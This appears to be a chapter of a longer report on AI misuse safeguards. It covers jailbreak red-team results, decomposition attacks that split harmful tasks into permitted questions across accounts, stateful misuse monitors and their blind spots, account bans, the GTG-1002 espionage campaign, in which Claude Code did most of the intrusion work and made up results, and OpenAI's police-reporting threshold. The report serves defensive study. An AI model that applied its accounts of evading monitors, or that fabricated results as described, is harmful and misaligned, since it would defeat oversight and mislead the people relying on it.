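A low average success rate can also hide the fact that every model failed. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the government institute had tested 22 models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and found all of them vulnerable. It identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of about 3.4%.

Another OpenAI test is closer to what a persistent attacker would do. The attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and adapts to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. OpenAI tested the model alone, so the public version, which also has classifiers, should be harder to break.

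### The time an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute's red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and recorded how long this took, for the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The Institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by then, but that number covers all its research, not only its attacks on safeguards.

The report compares attempts to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit an already public flaw in the first system, while an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new method to jailbreak the second. The Institute estimates that the effort increased about 40-fold and expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

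Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and the first result depended on a flaw someone else had already found. Seven hours of work also would not deter an expert who had spent months planning an attack. The increase matters more if most would-be attackers are not experts.

Protection also varies widely between topics. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break. The Institute found that some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

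More capable models were not much better protected. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. The Institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work and money companies put into them. The UK government said "huge strides are being made" when it announced the report, but acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

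### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers against large numbers of outside attackers. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Each received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version.

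Anthropic opened that version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get it to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people tried, over about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants got answers to all eight questions over the next two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

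About 99% of participants failed, although they presumably volunteered because they thought they might succeed. The average participant spent about 11 hours on the challenge. The total of 3,700 hours is hard to compare with the Institute's seven hours because it includes the time of everyone who failed, and a few specialists might have needed much less.

Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody making a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same weakness. In normal use, the company could have updated the classifiers when it found a flaw and investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

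The programmer Simon Willison criticised the first test for counting only universal jailbreaks, since one that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. A participant who got detailed answers to nine questions out of ten would have been counted as failing. This matters more for the digoxin poisoner, who needs only one answer, than for someone making a chemical weapon, who probably needs many. Testing for a method that works across questions is therefore reasonable for chemical weapons.

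Later versions of the classifiers use less computation and block fewer legitimate questions. Attackers have still sometimes got past Anthropic's newer safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Tests of the 2026 models

In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the British red team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. That was slightly less than the seven hours in the 2025 comparison, but the 2025 attack had targeted biology, which companies defend most heavily. Six hours may be an improvement on the 10 minutes that Davies had reported for harmful content outside biology.

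OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, describes attacks by three sets of testers. OpenAI's own automated search used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. Four private red-teaming organisations had access for over a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours.

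The Institute and the private testers had access that ordinary attackers lack. They could see how the classifiers scored each attempt and read the reasoning of the model that monitored the conversation. The Institute also had the exact wording of the policy. This access makes it easier to find weaknesses before launch, but an equally skilled outsider would probably take longer than the testers did.

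OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that the Institute had reported, but the Institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI thinks any model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

The non-profit FAR.AI tested four companies' models under identical conditions. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search, of 1,500 attacks on each model, found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those two was above $14,200. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas, which is a looser standard than Anthropic's.

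FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Institute found some in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. This is most likely because FAR.AI combined methods that were already public, while the Institute's experts had inside information and could develop new ones. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum and says passing does not make a model secure. Its results show that two of the companies had blocked a large collection of known attacks and two had not.

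The Astra card of September 2026 reports further progress. Astra replied safely to 99.8% of a set of severe biological requests, some of them from red-teaming, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured this on its own test set, so the result is weaker evidence than if an outside team had tried and failed to break the model.

### What a bypassed model delivers

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found little sign that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse and therefore less dangerous. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It cautioned, however, that a model's compliance does not show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

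OpenAI tested jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol with CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the model completed 10% of the tasks under the same jailbreak, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

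OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about methods that work on only one task, because a serious cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. A universal jailbreak removes most of the difficulty of getting through them all. An attacker who instead needed a separate jailbreak for each of 100 steps, with an independent 95% chance of success each time, would complete all 100 about 0.6% of the time.

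A bypass also becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable. In December 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network that the Institute spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours without human help. The Institute had removed the safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A jailbreak that preserved the model's abilities as well as the CyberGym one did would give an attacker most of that skill. The same seven hours of effort could therefore do much more damage than in 2025.

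### Two readings of the same results

The UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. One reading is that question restriction fails. Another is that a safeguard may still work well enough if bypassing it takes more effort than most would-be misusers can manage and slows the others down until the provider notices them. The two readings rest on different assumptions about attackers' skill, how they share methods and how quickly providers repair weaknesses.

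On the pessimistic reading, at least some people who want to do serious harm are as good at jailbreaking as professional testers, or can get help from someone who is. The optimistic reading is right only if such people are very rare. The public challenge supports the optimistic reading, since only four of 339 participants passed. The testers of GPT-5.6 also had information that attackers would not have, and many had experience with OpenAI's earlier models.

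Software can partly replace skill when a model is poorly defended. FAR.AI's unguided random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With expert guidance, the search found 385 and 231, using half as many attacks. An attacker who fails on one provider's model can also move to another's, so one provider's strong refusals limit misuse only if the models that are easy to break are also less useful to the attacker.

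Sharing jailbreaks could matter even more than skill at finding them. An earlier illustration assumed that 120 of ChatGPT's weekly users would use a weapons method if they had it. If they got past the safeguards at the same rate as participants in Anthropic's challenge, one or two would succeed. If one of them posted the jailbreak, all 120 could try it. The optimists are right only if people who find jailbreaks keep them private, sell them to few others or report them to the provider. Prizes encourage reporting, but an attacker with a valuable target may prefer secrecy, which at least limits how many people can use the jailbreak.

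If methods do spread, the damage depends on the speed of repair. In the earlier example of a shared jailbreak, harmful answers rose by about 220 a day. A repair within two days would limit the extra answers to about 450, while a repair after two months would allow more than 13,000. The pessimistic reading depends on repairs being slow, or blocking one version while similar ones still work. The Institute expects further jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which supports the second possibility. OpenAI reduced one attack from 10% to zero, which shows that a provider can stop a method it knows about, but OpenAI had found that method itself.

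A provider might notice an attacker before learning how the jailbreak works. Participants in the public challenge averaged nearly 900 chat interactions each, and anyone who sent that many suspicious messages to an ordinary assistant would stand out. This helps only if the provider looks at repeated attempts together and the attacker doesn't spread them over many accounts.

The Institute takes a position between the two readings. It does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, and some of the later models will be poorly protected. But strong safeguards on the best models can delay misuse. The Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

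The optimistic reading is more convincing for biological weapons than for hacking. Safeguards are strongest for biology, building a weapon requires many answers, and a wrong answer can waste weeks in the laboratory. People who want such weapons are not necessarily good at attacking software. Would-be hackers are more likely to have that skill, and they can often run the model's code to see immediately whether it works. This gives them something like the automatic grader in Anthropic's challenge. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of cyber ones.

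### Why a vetted team rarely attacks its own screen

An oracle's operators have no reason to jailbreak it as long as they accept the team's rules. An operator whose question is voted down can argue his case again at the next meeting. So the screen has to resist only a member who has turned against the team, or an outsider who has gained control of a member.

Such a member would be more dangerous than a typical user of a public assistant. Like the Institute's testers, he would know the exact rules and would have seen which questions failed and why. But in a team of ten under the nine-tenths rule, he would have to win over eight of his nine colleagues, and each failed attempt would make them more suspicious.

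Providers face a similar problem when they give verified users more freedom. OpenAI's list of threats for Astra includes trusted users' compromised accounts, because anyone who takes over such an account gains its permissions. A stolen password would be less useful in an oracle team, since the thief would still have to put the question to people who knew the operator.

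## Harmful tasks made of permitted questions

People use jailbreaks to get answers that the safeguards should refuse. Others who want to do harm don't need a jailbreak, because the provider is willing to answer every question they ask. The fourth condition for question restriction was that askers cannot assemble a refused answer from permitted ones. A screen that checks each question separately cannot meet this condition.

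Suppose a harmful task requires three pieces of information, A, B and C, each harmless alone. On a given day, 5,000 people ask an assistant for A, 20,000 for B and 400 for C, all for ordinary reasons. One more person asks for all three to carry out the task. The screen can stop this person only by refusing one of the pieces to everybody. Refusing C causes the fewest false blocks, 400 to stop one attack. A better classifier would not help, because it would correctly rate all three questions as harmless.

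*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case. In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, leaving one person dead and seven injured. He had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, and his questions included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. No provider would refuse that question, though the answer probably contributed little, since anyone can look up the law.

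The problem is older than public assistants. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already observed in *Thinking inside the box* that people can break a complex question into yes-or-no ones. This helps operators whose oracle may only answer yes or no, but it also means that limiting each answer does little unless someone also limits the series of answers.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applied similar reasoning to language models. A filter can check whether each reply is acceptable, but not what the reader will combine it with. The paper also points out that this kind of misuse is limited because the asker must know which parts to request and how they fit together. For example, a model that recites the alphabet supplies all the letters needed to write any forbidden text, but a user would have to know the text already to put them in the right order.

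Glukhov and colleagues describe a strict remedy in which the provider accepts only questions from a fixed list, with fixed answers, and checks every combination in advance. Even a list of 1,000 questions contains more than eight trillion different sets of five. They concede that the checking could require unreasonable resources. An assistant restricted in this way would also be little more than a reference book.

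### Measuring what a set of answers reveals

If the danger lies in the combination, a provider could try to measure the combination. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to do this. Most safety tests check whether a model gave a forbidden answer. Theirs checks how much closer the asker has come to knowing a forbidden fact after reading all the answers. They call this quantity impermissible information leakage:

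leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₀ is the asker's confidence in the correct forbidden answer before asking any questions, and p₁ is their confidence afterwards. If one asker goes from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log(9), or about 2, using natural logarithms. If another goes from 0.1% to 0.9%, confidence also rises ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02. The first asker now practically has the answer, while the second is still almost certain to be wrong. The leakage is the same whether the change in confidence came from one alarming reply or a dozen dull ones.

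Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. On average, indirect questions extracted more information than a standard jailbreak method and triggered the safety filters less often.

They also worked out how a provider could guarantee a limit on leaks. Suppose it wants no series of 100 questions to leak more than 1 unit in total. If the answers are independent, it can limit each one to 0.01 units. Otherwise, the limit per answer may have to be stricter. One way to meet such a limit is to give the real answer only some of the time and an empty reply the rest of the time. If the most revealing answer could leak 0.5 units, the provider can give the real answer at most 2% of the time.

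Ordinary users would get the same 2%, and few of them would keep using the system. The method is meant to prove that a guarantee is possible, not to serve as a product. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove that every method of limiting leakage limits how much other people can learn. The limit is strictest for people whose questions are closest to the attacker's, so a toxicologist might lose information even if a cook does not.

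They compare the problem to one in data privacy. Organisations used to publish records after removing the names, but researchers found they could still identify people from unusual combinations of the remaining details. Computer scientists responded with differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of noise so that no release reveals much about any one person. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because an average remains useful with a little noise, but a nurse who asks for a dose of digoxin needs the exact number.

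The measure is also hard to apply outside an experiment. The provider would have to estimate what each asker knew beforehand and know which answers the same person had read.

### Who puts the answers together

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) concentrates on that second difficulty. It distinguishes linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example because they came from one account. An access coalition is whoever receives a set of answers and can put them together. The two often differ. A family may share one account for unrelated purposes, and one person may have separate accounts for work and home.

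Three accounts with no visible connection may ask for A, B and C on the same afternoon. They may belong to three unrelated people, or one person may be collecting all three answers. The provider's records are identical in both cases. Any rule based on those records will therefore treat both cases alike, so it can't block an attack without also turning away innocent users.

Studying the same records more closely does not help. The provider can have a model draft the answers first, score how similar the requests are, or run a larger classifier, but these all rely on information that is the same in both cases. Sun and colleagues argue that the provider needs other evidence, such as a reliable identity check or a trustworthy record of what somebody did with an answer.

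They then ask how well an ideal defender could do. This defender has the complete records and always recognises which piece each request would supply. The attacker gets one attempt at each piece. If nothing in the records distinguishes the attacker's requests from everybody else's, the best possible result for a single task is a straight line:

chance that the attack succeeds = 1 − B / D

B is the number of false blocks the provider accepts, and D is the number needed to stop the attack for certain. In the example above, D is 400. A provider willing to make 200 false blocks on average could refuse C on half of all days, chosen at random, and the attack would succeed half the time. Reducing the attack's chance of success further would require more false blocks.

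The provider can stop attacks with far fewer false blocks if ordinary users are persistent and recognisable. Suppose the 400 people who want C have asked for it many times before, and the attacker arrives as a stranger. The provider can then answer the regulars and block the newcomer. Sun and colleagues calculated that stopping every attack in their test set required wrongly blocking about 0.80% of the innocent requests for the same pieces when ordinary users were persistent, and 17.54% when they also arrived as strangers.

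A public assistant such as ChatGPT has subscribers with years of history, but also many recent arrivals and people who use it without logging in. A rule that restricted newcomers would mainly affect the last two groups.

The advantage of recognising regular users also shrinks when an attacker can try again. After each attempt, the attacker learns whether the request got through and can use that to improve the next one. The provider learns too little to improve in the same way, because it can't tell from its records whether it blocked an attacker or a legitimate customer.

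### A test of ten policies

Sun and colleagues tested these ideas on 91 programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused each task when asked directly, and a weaker model without safeguards could not complete it alone. The tasks required 365 separate pieces of code. They also collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces, representing users who wanted one piece and would not combine it with the others. They ran the code from each answer to confirm that it did the same job as the piece in the attack.

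This test is harder than most because its innocent traffic included matched requests from people who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. A monitor can look effective if all the innocent traffic is about topics like recipes and holidays.

The researchers allowed false blocks on at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They tested ten policies, apparently including a baseline with no defence and a privileged policy that received the exact list of which request supplied which piece, which leaves eight that a provider might use. None of the ten stopped the attacks while staying within both limits. Attacks usually succeeded against the policies that stayed within the limits, and the few good results for the defence largely disappeared once attackers could try again.

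Five of the eight scoring methods ranked a request for one of the pieces above an unrelated request at least 96% of the time, so poor understanding of the requests was not the main reason. But they could not tell an attacker's request for a piece from anyone else's. Among the policies within the caps, those that blocked any of the pieces blocked attackers and innocent users at about the same rate. The privileged policy recognised every piece perfectly and could stop every attack, but only by blocking about 22% of the matched requests.

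For comparison, the researchers included a hypothetical defender that knew who would combine the answers. It stopped every attack and blocked nothing by mistake.

The test's caps on false blocks were fairly generous. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, wrongly blocking 0.5% of unrelated messages would mean about 12.5 million false blocks a day. The 0.5% rate is also ten times the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic's researchers reported for their newer weapons classifiers. A provider that wanted to stay near the lower rate could wrongly block far fewer messages than the test allowed.

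There are several reasons to be cautious about the results. The work is a preprint, and its catalogue of tasks is fixed, synthetic and limited to programming. A language model wrote the matched requests, and the researchers chose how to divide them among users because no public data show how real users share answers. An attack also counted as successful once the attacker had received every piece, even if the pieces would not have worked together. That shortcut is reasonable for small programs, which a computer can test at once, but it would be much less reasonable for biology, where someone with all the right answers may still fail in the lab.

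Other choices favoured the defenders. Some policies had the list of pieces in advance, whereas a real provider does not know every harmful task someone might attempt. The argument about identical records does not depend on that list. It remains uncertain how often real attacks leave records that look just like ordinary use.

### Monitors with a memory

Attackers do not always hide the connection between their questions, and a monitor that can detect it has a much better chance of stopping them. Sun and colleagues describe several earlier systems with good reported results when they had access to the whole exchange. One of them, TurnGate, looks for the earliest reply in a conversation that would complete something harmful. It can allow the earlier questions and block the one that would lead to that reply, without refusing the same question to everyone else.

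Brown and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 on a user's whole history instead of a single conversation. They first needed questions that strong models refuse and weak models cannot answer, since an attacker would not need the strong model if a weak one could answer. Only about 1% of their machine-written candidates qualified, leaving 50 questions in biology and a smaller set in cybersecurity.

Their results confirm that indirect questions are hard to recognise one at a time. A standard safety classifier ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 71% of the time when the prompts were jailbreaks, but only 60% of the time when they were parts of a larger question. Guessing would score 50%. Training the classifier on examples of both raised these figures to 89% and 76%.

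Their defence keeps a list of each user's most suspicious questions, as rated by the classifier, up to a limit of 30. Whenever the user asks something new, a model reads the whole list and judges whether the questions together amount to misuse. Because the list keeps the most suspicious questions rather than the most recent ones, months of ordinary use do not erase an early warning sign. Each check takes only one extra run of the model.

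With a large model reading the list, the defence ranked harmful users above harmless ones 86% of the time, compared with 71% when the same model judged questions one at a time. With a smaller model, the rate rose only from 76% to 79%. This difference makes sense because noticing that several ordinary questions belong to one project takes more reasoning than spotting one alarming question.

Using the list makes flags more accurate, but not yet accurate enough to justify blocking people automatically. In one test, only one in a hundred of an attacker's questions was part of something harmful. At the setting that caught 90% of the harmful cases, about 1.5% of flags were correct when questions were judged singly, and 13% were correct when the list was used. A human reviewer would much prefer the second set of flags, though nearly nine in ten would still be wrong.

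The defence also relies on each person keeping one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might not, but argue that using many accounts takes money and effort and can itself look unusual. They cite a spying campaign described in a November 2025 Anthropic report. The attackers had split their intrusions into requests that looked plausible on their own, but Anthropic still connected the activity and banned the accounts.

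A monitor can also look for connections between accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for AI agents, which carry out programming work in many steps. Comparing every request with every other would be infeasible for a public assistant, because 2.5 billion messages a day make about three billion billion pairs. The monitor instead sorts each new request into a group of similar ones and compares it only with a summary of each group. When a group has collected enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model checks the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one attack. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

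The researchers hid simulated attacks among harmless traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-block rate caught 55%. With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks, with a false-block rate of 2.35% to 3.09%.

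It also caught attacks earlier, which matters because an attacker who has received only A and B may have nothing usable. Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions. Their attempts exposed weaknesses that the researchers corrected, and showed that the monitor was good at catching repeated jailbreaks, since people tend to reuse a method with small changes.

Brown and colleagues write that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem. Its advantage over ordinary monitoring shrank as harmless traffic grew, and harmful messages make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of theirs. If one message in a million is harmful, as in the earlier arithmetic, each harmful message comes with 10,000 times as much harmless traffic as in their harder test.

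Sun and colleagues adapted this monitor for an experiment, where it blocked nothing at the setting chosen to fit the caps. The two results are compatible because the harmless traffic differed. In the simulated traffic, the harmless conversations were ordinary programming and web tasks, so the pieces of an attack resembled one another more than they resembled the background. In Sun's test, thousands of innocent requests were for the same pieces. Grouping similar requests is therefore likely to work best when the pieces are unusual. If thousands of people ask about A, B and C every day, a group of similar requests will come almost entirely from innocent people.

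All these monitors depend on stored histories, which are themselves sensitive. Bostrom, for example, worries about a future tyrant with access to old search queries. Identity checks would make the histories more complete and more revealing.

### One log for the whole team

A vetted team has much of what the imaginary defender had. One log records every question since the first day and who asked it. The supervisor can safely assume that all the operators share answers, so there is no need to work out which ones do. If one operator asks for A in March, another for B in May and a third for C in June, anyone who reads the log can notice what the three answers make together.

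The small number of questions matters as much as the names. A colleague can read a log of 50 questions in an hour and consider them together. If something looks wrong, the colleague can ask the three operators what they are working on, which gives the team the kind of outside evidence that a provider lacks. The team can also refuse C to these operators this time without refusing it to 400 other people.

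The team can use the log to keep a running total of what the oracle has revealed. Glukhov and colleagues' guarantee depends on a limit on how many answers one reader can collect, which a team can enforce by closing the session. A provider can limit questions per account, but this limits each reader only if each has one account and nobody passes answers on.

Even a complete log contains only what the team asked its own oracle, and an operator could get C from a library or a public assistant. The reviewers also have to recognise the harmful whole from its parts. They could probably do so for a known poison, but a superintelligence might supply the parts of something that no human had thought of.

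## Monitoring and banning users

When an assistant refuses a question, the user can ask a different one a minute later. A ban stops the user from asking anything, at least from the same account. The fifth condition for question restriction was that those in charge can hold askers accountable. A provider has to do this by judging people on what they type and how they use the service.

A poisoner's first question about digoxin looks the same as a nurse's, but over the following month the poisoner might also ask whether a pathologist would test for the drug and how quickly a life insurer pays out. A crime novelist could ask all three questions, so they don't prove that the user is planning a murder, but anyone who read them together would have reason to look further.

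OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company uses software to search for violations of its rules. The software relies on classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Users and outsiders can also report violations. Staff may then review what the software has flagged and warn the user, limit the account or close it, depending on how serious the violation is and whether the user has done it before.

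Some investigations begin with leads from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how, after a lead from WhatsApp, the company banned a Cambodian network that ran romance and investment scams. OpenAI then shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

### What the provider can see

How much a provider knows about a user, and how much a ban achieves, depends on how the person gets access.

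| Kind of user | What the provider usually has | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| No account | The conversation, a network address and some details of the device | Very little, as there is no account to close |
| Free account | An email address or phone number, and past conversations | The user has to sign up again |
| Paid account | The same, plus payment details | The user needs a new account and perhaps another card |
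| Business contract | The company's identity and its traffic, but often not who is behind each request | The whole company may lose access |

A provider that sells access to a business may know a lot about the business but almost nothing about the people using that access. Anthropic asks government agencies that want a business customer's data to approach the customer directly where possible. The customer may not know who is using its access either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the code that identifies its software to Anthropic, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account immediately would have stopped them but also cut off the company whose key they had stolen.

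### What the published figures count

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The latest figure is 11.4 million for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier rows in the table come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions of Anthropic's Transparency Hub.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
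|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These figures are for accounts rather than people, and one spammer may have opened hundreds. Anthropic does not break down the total by reason, and it bans accounts for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude from a country it does not serve, among other reasons. The nearly eightfold rise in early 2026 could therefore reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or stricter enforcement of a rule unrelated to danger.

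Serious misuse probably accounts for a tiny share of banned accounts. Anthropic banned more than two million accounts in 2025, while its study of accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 covered 832 of them. Its threat reports cover even fewer cases, which Anthropic chooses because they are notable or new. OpenAI's threat reports count networks, each of which can contain any number of accounts. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

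The largest published numbers of referrals are for child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period, about 84% of them because an uploaded file matched known abuse material. Matching a file requires far less judgement than deciding whether someone who writes about violence means it. Neither company's page lists how many users it reported to the police for planning violence, and OpenAI's has no total for bans.

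### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to GTG-1002, its label for a group it said was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. It broke into a handful of them.

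The spies used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving permission. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the spies had to check its results.

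The users' sustained activity exposed them. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several a second, faster than any person could type. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that one of the company's automated systems had prompted staff to investigate. The pattern of use also helped Anthropic attribute the campaign, because the users kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. Checking any single question would not reveal these patterns.

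Graham said detection came within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as they found them, so some accounts may have stayed open for more than three weeks. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, considered two weeks fast for such a difficult case but pointed out that the attackers could use the AI throughout. An intrusion can succeed in far less time. In one theft that Anthropic described in September 2026, criminals were taking data in bulk within hours of first gaining access.

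Outside experts doubted parts of Anthropic's account. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation a hybrid of AI and human direction and found the 90% figure hard to accept. She thought existing automation could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York universities, thought the attacks were trivial but the AI's role in coordinating them was alarming.

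Much of this disagreement comes from the percentage, which has no obvious unit. In the example above, people contributed about 3 or 4% of the work measured by time, but most of it measured by decisions that mattered. Anthropic's figure is the model's share of the work, but the security researcher Dan Tentler, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, seemed to treat it as the share of requests the model obeyed. He asked why attackers should get what they wanted from a model 90% of the time when other people could not.

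A more serious complaint was that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder. It also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Graham told Congress that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partners, including other AI companies, which would have helped them but did not let anyone else verify the account.

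Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its latest threat report, so doubts about how independently the model acted matter less than they did in 2025. Relying on the company's own records is still a problem, because almost everything the public knows about such campaigns comes from firms that sell the models and want to appear vigilant.

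### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers decided that the user had broken the usage policy but found no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI closed the account and did not report her to the police. The police confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

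The reviewers apparently disagreed. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which relays press reports, says about a dozen employees looked at the account, some wanted to call the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that represents plaintiffs and is critical of OpenAI, so its version needs some caution, but O'Leary's letter is consistent with it.

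Every provider that looks for signs of violence has to choose a threshold for reporting people. OpenAI's rule required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. This threshold spares most people who are angry, writing fiction or boasting, but it also misses dangerous people who never tell ChatGPT whom they will attack, how or when.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers examine 100,000 accounts a year for violent content and that ten of these belong to people who will attack somebody. Under a strict rule, the reviewers report 200 accounts, including three of the ten. Under a looser rule, they report 10,000, including eight. The looser rule leads them to report five more attackers to the police, but also 9,795 more people who won't attack anyone, or nearly 2,000 for each extra attacker. That may still be worthwhile if the police can check a report quickly and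 tactfully. If they arrive armed at the home of a teenager who was writing a story, the report itself can do serious harm.

After the shooting, OpenAI said it had loosened its reporting criteria some months earlier, with advice from experts in mental health and law enforcement. A user no longer has to name a target, a method and a time to be reported. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account. This is weak evidence of how well the criteria work, since almost anyone would report that account knowing what followed. Judging them would require knowing how many other people OpenAI reports under them and what the police find when they follow up. The company promised Canada more openness about its reports to the police, so it may eventually publish some of this information.

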